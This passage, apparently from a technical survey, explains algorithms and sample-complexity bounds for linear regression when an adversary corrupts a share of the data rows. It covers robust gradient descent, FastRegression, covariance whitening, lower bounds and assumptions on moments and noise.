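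The cut in the published proof is of order ε^(−1/2). With that cut, a product could be as large as 1/ε², and the same argument would require d/ε² rows. The lower cut gives the bound of order 1/ε that the rest of the proof uses.

The remaining difficulty is that S may depend on u, but the same S must work for every v. The proof treats this as a game in which one player chooses the weights and the other chooses v, possibly at random. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a single weighting works for every v if, for each distribution over v, some weighting works against that distribution. The proof summarises the distribution by a matrix and draws a Gaussian vector with that matrix as its covariance, which reduces the problem to the case of one direction.

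### What the user must supply

The published pseudocode takes the data, ε and the length of θ* as inputs, but the user also needs to know κ, σ and the scale of the clean features. The number of steps is of order κ log(‖θ*‖/(εσκ)), which depends on κ and σ. The step size is 1, which is safe only if the largest eigenvalue of Σ is at most 1. The proof also assumes that no clean feature vector is longer than a constant times √d. The user can ensure this by deleting longer rows at the start, which removes few clean rows.

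Rough bounds are enough for most of these quantities. A loose upper bound on ‖θ*‖ or κ only adds steps, which increase the running time but don't reduce accuracy because every step uses all the rows.

### Fewer steps with momentum

Plain gradient descent takes about κ steps. On clean data, Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent takes only about √κ because it uses momentum, which means each step also draws on the direction of earlier ones. Momentum can also carry errors forward, and Devolder, Glineur and Nesterov showed in 2014 that accelerated descent may do worse than plain descent with some kinds of gradient error. Prasad and colleagues left open whether acceleration could help with robust gradients, and Jambulapati, Li and colleagues proved that it can in *Robust Regression Revisited* (2021).

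Their algorithm works in phases. Each phase begins with a bound R on the distance to θ* and halves it:

1. Start two points, θ and v, at the current estimate.
2. Take a weighted average y of the two points and estimate the gradient at y robustly.
3. Replace θ with the point reached by a short step from y against the gradient.
4. Move v against the same gradient, by a step size that grows in proportion to the number of steps taken so far.
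5. If either point has left the ball of radius R around the phase's starting point, replace it with the nearest point of the ball.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 about √κ times, then return θ.

The ball keeps y within 2R of θ*, so the error of the estimated gradient never exceeds order √ε(σ + R). Without the ball, the large steps of v could move y far from θ*, where the clean gradients vary more and robust estimates are less accurate.

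The proof bounds the sum of two terms: the excess loss at θ multiplied by a factor that grows like t², where t is the number of steps, and half the squared distance from v to θ*. With exact gradients this sum never increases. With robust gradients, while R is well above the final error, step t adds at most about t√ε·R², so √κ steps add at most about κ√ε·R². If ε is below a small constant divided by κ², the sum stays below R². The factor t² is then of order κ, so the excess loss is at most of order R²/κ. With enough steps, this puts θ within R/2 of θ*.

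Acceleration therefore changes neither the limit on ε nor the final error, which is still of order σκ√ε. The algorithm still needs about d/ε rows. Its running time is nd√κ up to logarithmic factors, compared with ndκ/ε⁶ for the algorithm of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues. The factor 1/ε⁶ disappears because Jambulapati and colleagues use a faster robust mean estimator based on work by Dong, Hopkins and Li.

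Momentum reduces the number of steps only modestly unless corruption is very rare. It divides them by about √κ, and the limit on ε keeps √κ below about ε^(−1/4). With constants set to 1, this factor is at most about 3 at 1% corruption. A tenfold reduction requires κ = 100, where the guarantee allows only 0.01% corruption. The guarantee still covers far more problems than the later one by Marchis and Loh. The same method also speeds up robust logistic regression and support vector machines.

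The accelerated algorithm needs more information about scale. Its mean estimator reduces the weights of suspicious rows until the mean square of the gradients falls below a threshold that depends on σ and R. The user must therefore supply σ, ε, the largest and smallest eigenvalues of Σ, and a bound on the distance from the starting point to θ*.

### Where the Euclidean analysis loses a factor of κ

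Both methods measure progress by the parameter error, which must grow to some extent with κ. Suppose the only feature is always ±1/√κ. An adversary who can shift the predictions by σ√ε without detection can then shift the coefficient by σ√(κε). Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove in general that, under their assumptions, no method's parameter error can be independent of κ.

Bakshi and Prasad proved in 2021 that the best achievable prediction error does not depend on κ, although their algorithm is slow and uses many rows. The fast methods guarantee a prediction error of order σκ√ε. Jambulapati and colleagues trace the factor κ to two conversions between prediction error and Euclidean length, one for the gradients and one for the parameters, each of which contributes a factor of √κ.

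An example with κ = 10 shows the loss in the parameters. Two uncorrelated features have variances 1 and 0.1, the noise has σ = 1, and 1% of the rows are corrupted. With constants set to 1, the gradient estimate can be wrong by √ε = 0.1. If the descent stops where the estimated gradient is zero, the population gradient Σ(θ − θ*) has length 0.1. The consequences depend on its direction:

| Direction of the gradient error | Error in the coefficient | Prediction error |
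|---|---|---|
| Feature with variance 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Feature with variance 0.1 | 1 | 0.32 |

The Euclidean analysis takes the larger coefficient error, 1, which occurs for the weak feature, and converts it into a prediction error as if it belonged to the strong feature. This gives a bound of 1, while the true worst case is 0.32, smaller by a factor of √κ.

The gradient estimates still lose accuracy. As with Sever, the strong feature determines how much variance the estimator tolerates in every direction, so the error can be 0.1 along the weak feature too.

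### Why the limit on ε rises from 1/κ² to 1/κ

The choice of error measure also affects how much corruption the proof can tolerate. The earlier variance bound implies that the clean gradients have standard deviation at most of order σ + p in any direction, where p is the prediction error. A robust gradient estimate therefore has error at most of order √ε(σ + p).

As in Sever's analysis, if θ is a fit and the average gradient there is also a good robust estimate, the population gradient has length at most C√ε(σ + p) for some constant C. Since the smallest eigenvalue of Σ is 1/κ, the prediction error is at most √κ times the length of the population gradient. This gives

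p ≤ C√(κε)·(σ + p).

If C√(κε) is at most 1/2, then p is at most 2Cσ√(κε). This bound therefore holds when ε is below a constant divided by κ.

The Euclidean analysis replaces p on the right-hand side with the parameter error r, which can be √κ times larger. It also bounds r by κ times the length of the population gradient. Together, these steps give r ≤ Cκ√ε·(σ + r), which is useful only if ε is below a constant divided by κ².

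With constants set to 1, the tolerated share rises from 1% to 10% for κ = 10, and from 0.01% to 1% for κ = 100. Near either limit the guarantee is still weak, because the bound on the prediction error is about as large as the noise. At lower corruption the bound is tighter, falling from 0.32σ to 0.1σ for κ = 10 and ε = 0.1%. The proofs cover only ε within these limits, but they do not show that robust gradient descent fails when ε is larger.

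### Alternating between fits and filters

To use this argument, an algorithm must find row weights and a parameter θ that meet two conditions at the same time:

- θ nearly minimises the weighted squared loss, so the weighted average gradient is close to zero.
- The weighted gradients at θ have a small mean square in every direction.

Bakshi and Prasad had used a similar argument in their 2021 algorithm, which searches for the weights and θ together by solving a large semidefinite program. Jambulapati and colleagues replace the joint search with FastRegression, a procedure in the style of Sever. A least-squares fit meets the first condition when the weights are fixed, and a filter meets the second when θ is fixed. But each step can undo the other, because a new fit changes all the gradients and new weights change the best fit.

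Their solution is to watch the weighted loss as well, since both operations can only lower it. The main loop runs as follows:

1. Fit weighted least squares to the current rows, and call the result θ.
2. Compute the gradients at θ, and reduce the weights of rows that stand out until the mean square in every direction is below a threshold.
3. Fit again with the new weights. If this lowers the weighted loss by less than a set amount, return the old θ and stop. Otherwise, let θ be the new fit and go back to step 2.

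If the second fit barely lowers the loss, the old θ was already close to the minimum for the new weights, so it meets both conditions. Otherwise, the loss falls by more than the set amount, which can happen only a limited number of times because the loss cannot fall below zero.

Sever deletes whole rows, whereas FastRegression multiplies each row's weight by 1 minus the ratio of the row's score to the largest score. The row with the largest score loses all its weight, and a row with half that score loses half its weight.

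The algorithm first deletes rows with extremely long feature vectors and filters the features themselves. This limits the curvature of the weighted loss, so that a small fall in the loss guarantees a small average gradient. The algorithm then runs the loop in phases, and each phase halves a bound R on the prediction error. A phase first reduces the weights of rows with large squared residuals until the weighted loss is of order R². The loop stops when a new fit lowers the loss by less than about R²/κ, so each phase needs at most about κ fits.

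Once R is of order σ, a last phase uses the stricter stopping amount εσ². It needs at most about 1/ε fits and ends with a prediction error of order σ√(κε). The theorem relies on this last phase, but the published pseudocode calls the halving routine again instead.

The total number of fits is about 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors, because κ must be below about 1/ε. At 1% corruption, that is roughly 100 fits, ignoring constants. The user can choose any fast least-squares solver, but the guaranteed running time is never better than that of the accelerated gradient method. The required inputs are also similar: ε, σ, the eigenvalue bounds, and a starting point with a bound on its prediction error. Jambulapati and colleagues report no experiments, so the evidence for FastRegression is entirely theoretical.

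### Why permanent filtering takes more rows

FastRegression needs about d²/ε³ + d/ε⁴ rows and noise with bounded fourth moments. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is about 11 million rows. This is far fewer than the 10¹² in Sever's regression guarantee, but robust gradient descent needs only about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The difference arises because FastRegression never restores weight it has removed. Robust gradient descent starts every step with all rows at full weight, so the good set S can change freely with θ. In FastRegression, a clean row that looks bad at one fit loses weight permanently, and over many fits these losses could use up the clean data.

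In the proof, the good set at each θ can therefore leave out only about an ε² share of the clean rows, instead of a share of order ε. Over about 1/ε fits, the extra clean rows lost add up to at most a share of order ε. The good set now keeps some rows with larger values of ⟨x, u⟩, which makes the averages harder to control, so the proof uses more data.

### Gaussian features: about d/ε⁴ rows

Jambulapati and colleagues left open whether a fast algorithm could achieve the better error and the looser limit on ε without needing so many more rows. In May 2026, Adil and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian features with unknown covariance, the same algorithm achieves both with about d/ε⁴ rows.

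| Algorithm | Rows | Limit on ε | Prediction error | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherapanamjeri and colleagues | d/ε | 1/κ² | σκ√ε | κ gradient steps |
| Accelerated descent, Jambulapati and colleagues | d/ε | 1/κ² | σκ√ε | √κ gradient steps |
| FastRegression, Jambulapati and colleagues | d²/ε³ + d/ε⁴ | 1/κ | σ√(κε) | 1/ε fits |
| FastRegression on Gaussian features, Adil and colleagues | d/ε⁴ | 1/κ | σ√(κε) | 1/ε fits |

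All entries omit constants and logarithmic factors.

In practice, the new bound helps only when d is very large. Jambulapati and colleagues had already noted that about d² + d/ε⁴ rows suffice for sub-Gaussian features, which include Gaussian ones. The d² term is larger than d/ε⁴ only when d exceeds 1/ε⁴, which is 10,000 at 10% corruption and 100 million at 1%. The result matters mainly because it shows that the better error can be achieved without the number of rows growing quadratically with d.

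The new proof replaces a single step of the old one. In the simplest case, where Σ is the identity, the proof must find a set of rows for every unit vector u. The set must contain all but about an ε² share of the rows, and the average of ⟨x, u⟩²⟨x, v⟩² over it must be bounded for every unit vector v. The set leaves out rows with ⟨x, u⟩² above 20/ε or squared length above 20d/ε².

The 2021 proof fixes a direction u and applies a general inequality for sums of random matrices to the terms ⟨x, u⟩²xxᵀ. A single term can have size about d because xxᵀ does, so the inequality only bounds the failure probability by about exp(−n/d). The proof has to cover a grid of about exp(d) directions u, so n/d must exceed d, which is why the proof needs about d² samples.

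Adil and colleagues split v into a part along u and a part along a unit vector u′ orthogonal to u. Since (a + b)² is at most 2a² + 2b², the square ⟨x, v⟩² is at most 2⟨x, u⟩² + 2⟨x, u′⟩². It is then enough to bound two averages:

- **The average of ⟨x, u⟩⁴.** This involves only one direction. Each term is at most 400/ε² and has mean at most 3, so Bernstein's inequality gives a failure probability of about exp(−cnε²) for a small constant c.
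- **The average of ⟨x, u⟩²⟨x, u′⟩².** The components of a standard Gaussian vector along orthogonal directions are independent. The proof can therefore treat the values ⟨x, u⟩² as fixed weights of at most 20/ε on independent squared Gaussians. The failure probability is then about exp(−cnε).

Neither probability gets worse as d grows, so about d/ε² rows are enough to cover the whole grid. The larger requirement of d/ε⁴ comes from showing that, for every direction u, few rows exceed the cut-off 20/ε. This requires estimating the share of such rows to within about ε² for all directions at once, which the proof does with the same kind of uniform bound as Sever's.

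For a general Σ, the proof whitens the features before it splits v. It can do this because the algorithm doesn't need to know Σ; only the proof uses it. The independence, however, is special to Gaussian features. If we assume only bounded fourth moments, x can have large components along u and u′ in the same rows even when these components are uncorrelated, which makes the second average much harder to control.

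Even for Gaussian features, reducing the error well below order σ√(κε) probably takes many more rows. Adil and colleagues also prove that efficient statistical query algorithms need at least roughly d² rows to do so.

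## Estimating the covariance first: about d² samples, and evidence that this cost is unavoidable

An analyst with enough rows can remove the dependence on κ by robustly estimating Σ, whitening the features with the estimate, and then running a regression algorithm designed for well-conditioned features. For Gaussian features this gives a prediction error of order σε log(1/ε), but the covariance estimate takes about d²/ε² rows. With unlimited computing time, about d/ε² rows would be enough. Several lower bounds suggest that fast algorithms cannot close this gap unless ε is small.

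### Robust whitening

The covariance estimate must have small relative error in every direction. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances 1 and 0.0001. An error of 0.001 hardly matters for the first variance but makes the estimate of the second useless.

If an estimate Σ̂ is accurate to within a relative error of 10%, vᵀΣ̂v lies between 0.9 and 1.1 times vᵀΣv for every vector v. Replacing each x with Σ̂^(−1/2)x then gives features with variance between 1/1.1 and 1/0.9 in every direction. The condition number of their covariance is at most 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22, even if κ was a million before. Robust gradient descent on the whitened features tolerates a constant fraction of corrupted samples and has a prediction error of order σ√ε. Multiplying the fitted parameter by Σ̂^(−1/2) gives the coefficients for the original features.

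The stronger guarantee, σε log(1/ε), requires a more accurate Σ̂ and the filter for Gaussian features with known covariance. That filter still works when Σ̂ has a relative error of order ε log(1/ε), and efficient robust estimators achieve this accuracy on Gaussian data.

The covariance matrix is the mean of xxᵀ, which has d² entries, so estimating it is a mean estimation problem in d² dimensions. A filter for this mean must check the variances of products of features, which depend on fourth moments. It needs a number of rows roughly proportional to d².

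These rows need no labels, because Σ depends only on the features. In their 2018 paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore require about d²/ε² unlabelled rows in addition to d/ε² labelled ones. Using unlabelled rows helps when labels are harder to collect than features. An adversary may corrupt an ε share of the unlabelled rows too. An analyst who divides one dataset between the two stages should do so at random, so that the corrupted rows aren't concentrated in one part.

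### What unlimited computing time can achieve

The benchmark is the regression depth of a candidate θ, defined as the smallest share, over all directions u, of rows whose gradient (⟨x, θ⟩ − y)x has a non-negative component along u. It measures how deep the zero vector lies among the gradients, in the same sense as Tukey's median. On clean data with symmetric noise, θ* has depth 1/2 because the gradients at θ* split evenly in every direction.

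For Gaussian features and noise, a parameter with prediction error p has depth at most 1/2 − arctan(p/σ)/π on clean data. An adversary who replaces an ε share of the rows can change each share by at most ε. The true parameter therefore still has depth at least 1/2 − ε, and any deeper parameter must satisfy arctan(p/σ)/π ≤ 2ε. With unlimited data, the deepest parameter has prediction error at most 0.063σ at 1% corruption and 0.32σ at 5%. Neither Σ nor κ appears in this bound, because only the sign of each component matters.

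With finite data, the observed shares must be within order ε of their true values for every θ and u at once, which takes about d/ε² rows. Adil and colleagues credit Gao with the resulting guarantee, an error of order σε from that many rows in exponential time. For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, this method needs d/ε² = 10⁵ rows, while the fast method needs d²/ε² = 10⁸, a thousand times as many.

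### A lower bound for statistical query algorithms

Nobody knows how to prove that every fast algorithm needs d² rows, so researchers prove limits for broad classes of algorithms. One such class is statistical query algorithms. For each query, the algorithm chooses a function with values between −1 and 1 and receives the function's mean over the data distribution, to within a tolerance τ. Answering a query from data takes about 1/τ² rows. Filters belong to this class because they use only averages, such as the variance along a direction or the share of points beyond a cut-off. According to Diakonikolas and colleagues, all recent algorithms for robust high-dimensional estimation also belonged to it in 2018.

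They proved that, for Gaussian features with unknown covariance and noise variance at most 1, no such algorithm can guarantee an error below order √ε unless it either makes a number of queries exponential in a power of d or uses a query that takes nearly d² rows to answer. The result holds under Huber contamination, and therefore under strong contamination, even if the analyst knows that every eigenvalue of Σ is between 1/2 and 1, so κ is at most 2. The difficulty comes from not knowing which direction has the smaller variance.

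In each hard example, the true parameter points along a secret direction v and has length of order √ε. Among clean rows with a given label y, the features have variance 1 in every direction orthogonal to v. Along v they have variance 2/3 and a mean μ proportional to √ε·y. The adversary adds rows with the same label, choosing their features so that the combined distribution along v has mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, as a standard Gaussian does.

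To see how many corrupted rows this takes, suppose they make up a share a of the rows with label y. To cancel the mean μ, they must lie on average about μ/a away on the other side, which adds at least about μ²/a to the variance. The clean rows leave room for an increase of only about 1/3, so a must be at least about 3μ², which is of order εy². Since the labels have variance 1, the corrupted share of all rows is of order ε. Hiding a much longer θ* would take more corrupted rows than the adversary has. If the analyst knew that Σ was the identity, the clean rows would leave almost no room for extra variance and the construction would fail.

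An algorithm can now find v only from fourth or higher moments. The proof measures how strongly two of these distributions, with secret directions v and v′, are correlated relative to data in which the features and label are independent. This correlation is of order ⟨v, v′⟩⁴, where the exponent is one more than the number of matched moments. Exponentially many directions have pairwise inner products of about 1/√d, which makes their correlations about 1/d². The square root of that correlation is 1/d, and a query with a much larger tolerance can rule out only a tiny share of the candidates. Achieving a tolerance of 1/d takes about d² rows.

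The bound is meaningful only when ε is at least of order 1/log d, because its full form is about d² divided by exp(C/ε), where C is an unspecified constant. With C = 1, d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this gives 45 rows, fewer than regression on clean data needs. With ε = 0.01, the divisor is about 10⁴³. The bound describes how the number of rows needed grows with d for a fixed ε, but does not predict that number for a dataset of ordinary size.

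### The price of ill-conditioning below d² rows

In 2026, Adil and colleagues extended this result to larger condition numbers, as long as εκ is below a constant. An efficient statistical query algorithm cannot guarantee a prediction error below order √(εκ) unless it uses a query that takes about d²/(√κ·exp(C/ε)) rows to answer. So for a fixed corrupted share and moderate κ, no algorithm in this class can improve on FastRegression's error of σ√(εκ) by more than a constant factor until the number of rows approaches d². At κ = 25 and ε = 1%, √(εκ) is 0.5, while the corresponding factor for the two-stage method, ε log(1/ε), is 0.046.

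The variance along the secret direction v is now only 1/κ, so the clean rows with a given label form a thin sheet perpendicular to v, and the few corrupted rows must supply nearly all the variance along v. One very wide Gaussian could supply it, but the correlation calculation becomes infinite when a Gaussian's variance is too large. For labels close to zero, Adil and colleagues instead use a mixture of four Gaussians with variance 1 and centres up to a distance of order 1/√ε. Larger labels need different mixtures. The exponential factor remains, so this bound too is informative only when ε is at least of order 1/log d.

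### When even beating zero is hard

FastRegression's limit on ε, a constant divided by κ, might only reflect how the proof works, but Adil and colleagues give evidence that regression is harder than the related problem of estimating a mean relative to an unknown covariance. For that problem, an efficient algorithm with about d rows has an error of order √(εκ) even when εκ is large.

The evidence concerns low-degree polynomial tests, which compute a polynomial of the whole dataset, with degree around log n, and use its value to decide which of two distributions produced the data. These tests cover many spectral methods, because about log n matrix multiplications are enough to approximate a top eigenvalue.

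A simple example shows the difficulty. Suppose the clean points are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction except an unknown direction v, where their variance is zero, so they all lie on a hyperplane. An ε fraction of corrupted points, with variance about 1/ε along v, brings the overall variance along v back to 1. If the first coordinate is the label and the others are features, each clean label is an exact linear function of its features, because every clean point z satisfies ⟨z, v⟩ = 0. A robust regression would therefore reveal the hyperplane. Low-degree tests appear to need about ε²d² samples to detect it. The features in this example typically have a condition number of about d.

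For smaller κ, Adil and colleagues also use the corrupted labels. They compare data in which the features and label are independent with data that follow a linear model along v. In the second case, the corrupted rows are Gaussian, with the opposite correlation between the label and the feature along v. The clean and corrupted rows together match the first three moments of the independent data.

Such corrupted rows can exist only if εκ is large enough. Suppose there is no noise and the label is δ times the feature along v. The label then has variance δ²/κ and covariance δ/κ with that feature. To cancel this covariance, the corrupted rows must have a covariance of about −δ/(εκ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of that covariance cannot exceed the product of the label's variance, δ²/κ, and the feature's variance, about 1/ε, within those rows. This gives approximately εκ ≥ 1; the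 exact condition is εκ ≥ 1 − ε. Below this threshold, corruption of this kind cannot fully hide the linear relationship. FastRegression's guarantee stops at the same threshold, up to a constant.

Low-degree tests cannot distinguish the two cases with fewer than about min(dε²κ², ε²d²) rows, up to logarithmic factors. A regression algorithm whose prediction error is a tenth of that from always guessing zero would distinguish them, because its estimate would point roughly along v and a simple test on fresh rows could confirm this. Efficient algorithms may therefore need this many rows to do clearly better than guessing zero. For d = 100,000, ε = 0.1 and κ = 100, that is about 10⁷ rows, whereas an algorithm with unlimited time would need a number of order d.

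This bound has no exp(C/ε) factor. It is informative whenever εκ exceeds a constant and ε is well above 1/√d (0.3% in this example).

### How strong the evidence is

The lower bounds for statistical query algorithms rely on no unproven assumptions, but they don't cover algorithms that use individual rows in other ways. The low-degree bound is also proved for polynomial tests, but extending it to all fast algorithms requires a conjecture by Hopkins. Adil and colleagues cite a recent counterexample to that conjecture but still regard the low-degree method as useful initial evidence.

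Low-degree bounds don't cover every fast algorithm, as a closely related problem shows. *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2024) discusses the search for a sparse vector hidden in a random subspace. If all the vector's entries are 0, 1 or −1, an algorithm based on lattice reduction can find it in subspaces of much larger dimension than the low-degree bound suggests. Such algorithms exploit exact arithmetic relations, which noise in the labels would normally destroy, so this exception gives little reason to expect a shortcut for noisy regression.

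### Fewer rows when corruption is rare

Estimating the covariance takes fewer rows when ε is small. The same 2024 paper gives an algorithm that estimates the covariance of Gaussian data to within 10% in every direction from about ε²d² + d rows, up to a small power of d. Earlier efficient algorithms needed about εd². For a million features and 1% corruption, this reduces the number of rows from about 10¹⁰ to 10⁸. Once ε is below 1/√d, corruption hardly increases the number of rows needed. A low-degree lower bound of about ε²d² + d suggests that efficient algorithms cannot do much better.

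Robust covariance estimation depends on showing that no small group of clean rows contributes much of the variance in any direction, because deleting such a group could change the variance substantially. For whitened features, this means bounding the sum of ⟨x, v⟩² over the group, divided by n, for every group of εn rows and every unit vector v.

The earlier method uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to bound this quantity by √ε times the square root of the average of ⟨x, v⟩⁴ over all rows. An eigenvalue calculation on a d² × d² matrix shows that this average is at most of order 1 + d²/n, so the bound is small only if n is well above εd².

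The new method replaces the top eigenvalue of the group's covariance matrix with the trace of a high power of that matrix. The trace expands into a sum of products of inner products between rows. These inner products depend on each other because they share rows, so bounding the whole sum at once gives a poor result. Diakonikolas and colleagues split the sum into parts that involve different numbers of distinct rows and bound each part separately. The resulting bound is about √ε·(1 + (d²/n)^(1/4)), up to a small power of d, and it is small once n is well above ε²d².

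This advance is theoretical for now because of the algorithm's running time. For any a > 0, the algorithm uses about ε²d^(2+2a) + d^(1+a) rows and takes time n^(O(1/a)). With a = 0.1 and a million features, the first term is 16 times larger than ε²d², and the running time is n raised to a power on the order of ten.

A covariance estimate accurate to within 10% is enough for whitening followed by robust gradient descent. The regression stage needs about d/ε rows, which is also 10⁸ for a million features and 1% corruption. Together, the two stages give a prediction error of order σ√ε for any κ, with far fewer than d² rows. This does not conflict with the 2018 lower bound, which concerns errors below √ε.

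Even an error below √ε may not always require d² rows when ε is small. The 2024 paper also estimates the mean of a Gaussian with unknown covariance with error slightly below √ε, using about ε^(2−t)d² rows for a small positive t, again up to a small power of d. That theorem is about means, but the 2018 regression bound used the same kind of hard distributions.

### Regression without a separate covariance estimate

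In *Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time*, Anderson, Bakshi and colleagues (2025) combine the two stages. For Gaussian features with any condition number, their algorithm achieves a prediction error of order ε log(1/ε) when the noise variance is 1, without ever outputting a covariance estimate.

The algorithm looks for a repaired dataset and a parameter θ′ that satisfy three conditions:

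- The repaired dataset agrees with the observed one on at least a 1 − ε share of the rows.
- In every direction, its fourth moment is at most 3 + ε log²(1/ε) times the square of its variance. For Gaussian data the ratio is exactly 3.
- The average gradient over the repaired dataset is zero at θ′.

An exact search could take exponential time, so the algorithm solves a sum-of-squares relaxation of these conditions, which is a large semidefinite program. It returns θ̂, an average value of θ′.

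The key inequality is that, for any vector u, the inner product of u with the population gradient Σ(θ̂ − θ*) is at most of order ε log(1/ε) · √(uᵀΣu), where √(uᵀΣu) is the standard deviation of the features along u. When u = θ̂ − θ*, this inner product is p², where p is the prediction error, and the bound is of order ε log(1/ε) · p. Dividing by p shows that the prediction error is at most of order ε log(1/ε). This bound doesn't depend on the condition number, because the inequality compares the gradient in each direction with the standard deviation of the features in that same direction.

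The algorithm still needs about d²/α² rows for a prediction error of α. Its advantage is in private regression. An algorithm is differentially private with budget b if changing one row multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^b. Anderson and colleagues achieve this by choosing the parameter at random, strongly favouring values that the robust estimate could reach after few changes to the data.

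A private two-stage method would have to release a covariance matrix with d² entries, which takes about d²/(αb) rows. Releasing only the d coefficients takes about d/(αb) rows. For d = 1,000, α = 0.1 and b = 0.01, this reduces the number of rows needed for privacy from 10⁹ to 10⁶. The total is still about 10⁸ because of the d²/α² term. With a looser privacy budget of b = 1, that term would exceed the number of rows either method needs for privacy, so releasing only the coefficients would hardly reduce the total.

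The quadratic term is probably necessary for private algorithms with a very small chance of failure. Changing k rows multiplies a private algorithm's probability of failure by at most e^(bk), so an algorithm that fails rarely enough on clean data must also succeed on corrupted data. Anderson and colleagues use this fact to extend the statistical query bound to private regression.

### Where the bounds do not meet

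The table compares the main guarantees for Gaussian features, ignoring constants, logarithms and small powers of d.

| Method | Rows | Prediction error | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest regression depth | d/ε² | σε | Exponential time |
| FastRegression | d/ε⁴ | σ√(εκ) | Requires ε below about 1/κ |
| 2024 covariance estimate, then robust gradient descent | ε²d² + d/ε | σ√ε | Very slow, though polynomial |
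| Accurate covariance estimate, then the Gaussian filter | d²/ε² | σε log(1/ε) | Quadratic number of rows |

The upper and lower bounds on the number of rows needed for an error well below √(εκ) both grow roughly as d² when the corrupted share ε is fixed, but they depend on ε differently. The two-stage method needs more rows as ε falls, because its target error falls too. At d = 1,000 and 1% corruption, d²/ε² is 10¹⁰. The lower bounds for this accuracy become weaker as ε falls, so they don't rule out a fast algorithm that uses far fewer rows when corruption is rare.

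A second gap remains for condition numbers κ between about 1/ε and √d. In the example with d = 100,000, ε = 0.1 and κ = 100, the low-degree bound is about 10⁷ rows, while estimating the covariance first requires about 10⁸. As of May 2026, Adil and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm that used only dε²κ² rows in this range, even if the error was allowed to be as large as order √(εκ).

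## What the features' tails and the noise must satisfy

Almost every guarantee so far assumes features with bounded fourth moments or lighter tails, and noise that is independent of the features. Both assumptions affect the best achievable error, even for an algorithm with unlimited time and data. *Robust Linear Regression* (Bakshi and Prasad, 2020), the preprint of their 2021 paper, works out the size of each effect.

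### Why bounded variance is not enough

A bound on the variance is enough to estimate a mean with error of order √ε, but it does not guarantee any accuracy in regression. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 rows and one feature. In 9,900 rows x and y are both 0, in 50 rows x = y = 10, and in 50 rows x = y = −10. The feature has variance 1, there is no noise, and the slope is 1. An adversary who controls 1% of the rows can flip the sign of all 100 nonzero labels.

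The altered data are identical to a clean sample from a model with slope −1. Any method must therefore give the same answer whether the true slope is 1 or −1, so its error is at least 1 in one of the two cases. Always guessing a slope of 0 achieves this minimum. If the two possible slopes were 100 and −100, the unavoidable error would be 100.

If only 0.01% of the rows are nonzero and they lie at ±100, the variance is still 1, and an adversary who controls 0.01% of the rows can do the same damage. The error therefore does not go to zero as ε does. Bakshi and Prasad prove this using a feature that is 0 except in an ε share of rows, where it follows a Student's t-distribution with tails so heavy that its variance is barely finite.

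These examples work because a tiny share of the rows carries all the information about the slope. Bounds on higher moments rule this out. Suppose the feature has variance 1 and a bounded kth moment, and an ε share of the rows lies at distance a from zero. Those rows add εaᵏ to the kth moment, so a is at most of order ε^(−1/k). They contribute εa² to the variance, which is therefore a contribution of order at most ε^(1−2/k). With k = 4 and ε = 1%, this is about a tenth of the variance, ignoring constants.

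### How the error depends on the moments and the noise

Bakshi and Prasad assume that the features have k bounded moments for an even k of at least 4, meaning that in every direction the kth moment is at most a constant times the variance raised to the power k/2. They assume the same of the noise. If the noise may depend on the features, they define θ* as the parameter with the smallest expected squared error on clean data, a definition that makes sense even when the true relationship is not linear.

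Under strong contamination, the prediction error is then of order σε^(1−1/k) if the noise is independent of the features, and σε^(1−2/k) if it is not. Neither bound depends on the condition number κ. Both require ε to be below a constant that depends on the moment bounds. At 1% corruption, and without constants, the errors are the following multiples of σ:

| Bounded moments k | Independent noise | Noise that may depend on the features |
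|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.032 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 0.032 |
| 16 | 0.013 | 0.018 |

The proof compares the clean distribution with another that satisfies the same moment bounds and differs from it on an ε share of the rows. Each distribution has a best-fitting parameter, at which its average gradient is zero. Any difference between the two parameters must come from the rows on which the distributions differ.

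By Hölder's inequality, if a quantity has a bounded qth moment, an ε share of the rows can contribute at most order ε^(1−1/q) to its average. Here the quantity is the noise times the feature vector's component along some direction. When noise and features are independent, the kth moment of this product is the product of the two kth moments, so q = k. Otherwise, large noise may coincide with large features, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds only the moment of order k/2, which gives the weaker rate ε^(1−2/k).

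The proof works if the moments of the product of the noise and the features, up to order k, are at most a constant times the products of their separate moments. Bakshi and Prasad call this condition, which is weaker than independence, negatively correlated moments. For example, suppose the noise is an independent variable, symmetric about zero, multiplied by a factor between ½ and 2 that depends on the features. The condition holds even though the spread of the noise varies from row to row. It can fail when the noise is largest in the rows with the most extreme features.

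### Are these rates the best possible?

Bakshi and Prasad describe both rates as optimal. An example adapted from their proof shows why this holds for dependent noise. A single feature x is uniform between −1 and 1 in 99% of the rows and equals ±3.16 in the other 1%. In one case, y = x + z in every row, where z is independent noise with variance 1. In the other case, y = z in the 1% of extreme rows and y = x + z in the rest.

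An adversary who controls 1% of the rows can make either case look like the other. The best straight line has slope 1 in the first case and 0.77 in the second, and the two lines' predictions typically differ by 0.15. So any estimator has a prediction error of at least 0.076, close to σ√ε = 0.1, in at least one of the cases. If the analyst knew that the noise was independent of the features, they could rule out the second case, and the ordinary rows would determine the slope.

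For independent noise, the published lower bound does not show that ε^(1−1/k) is the best possible error for features with a fixed moment bound, because the features in its example get heavier tails as ε shrinks. With k = 4 and ε = 1%, the fourth moment of one feature is about 100 times its squared variance, compared with 3 times for a Gaussian.

Some heavier-tailed features allow a smaller error. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* considers features whose density along every direction falls off like exp(−|t|^γ/2), for any fixed γ > 0. With independent Gaussian noise and Huber contamination, the best error for unlimited data is of order σε for every γ. However, the paper does not give a fast algorithm for achieving this error.

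### Why variance checks stop at √ε

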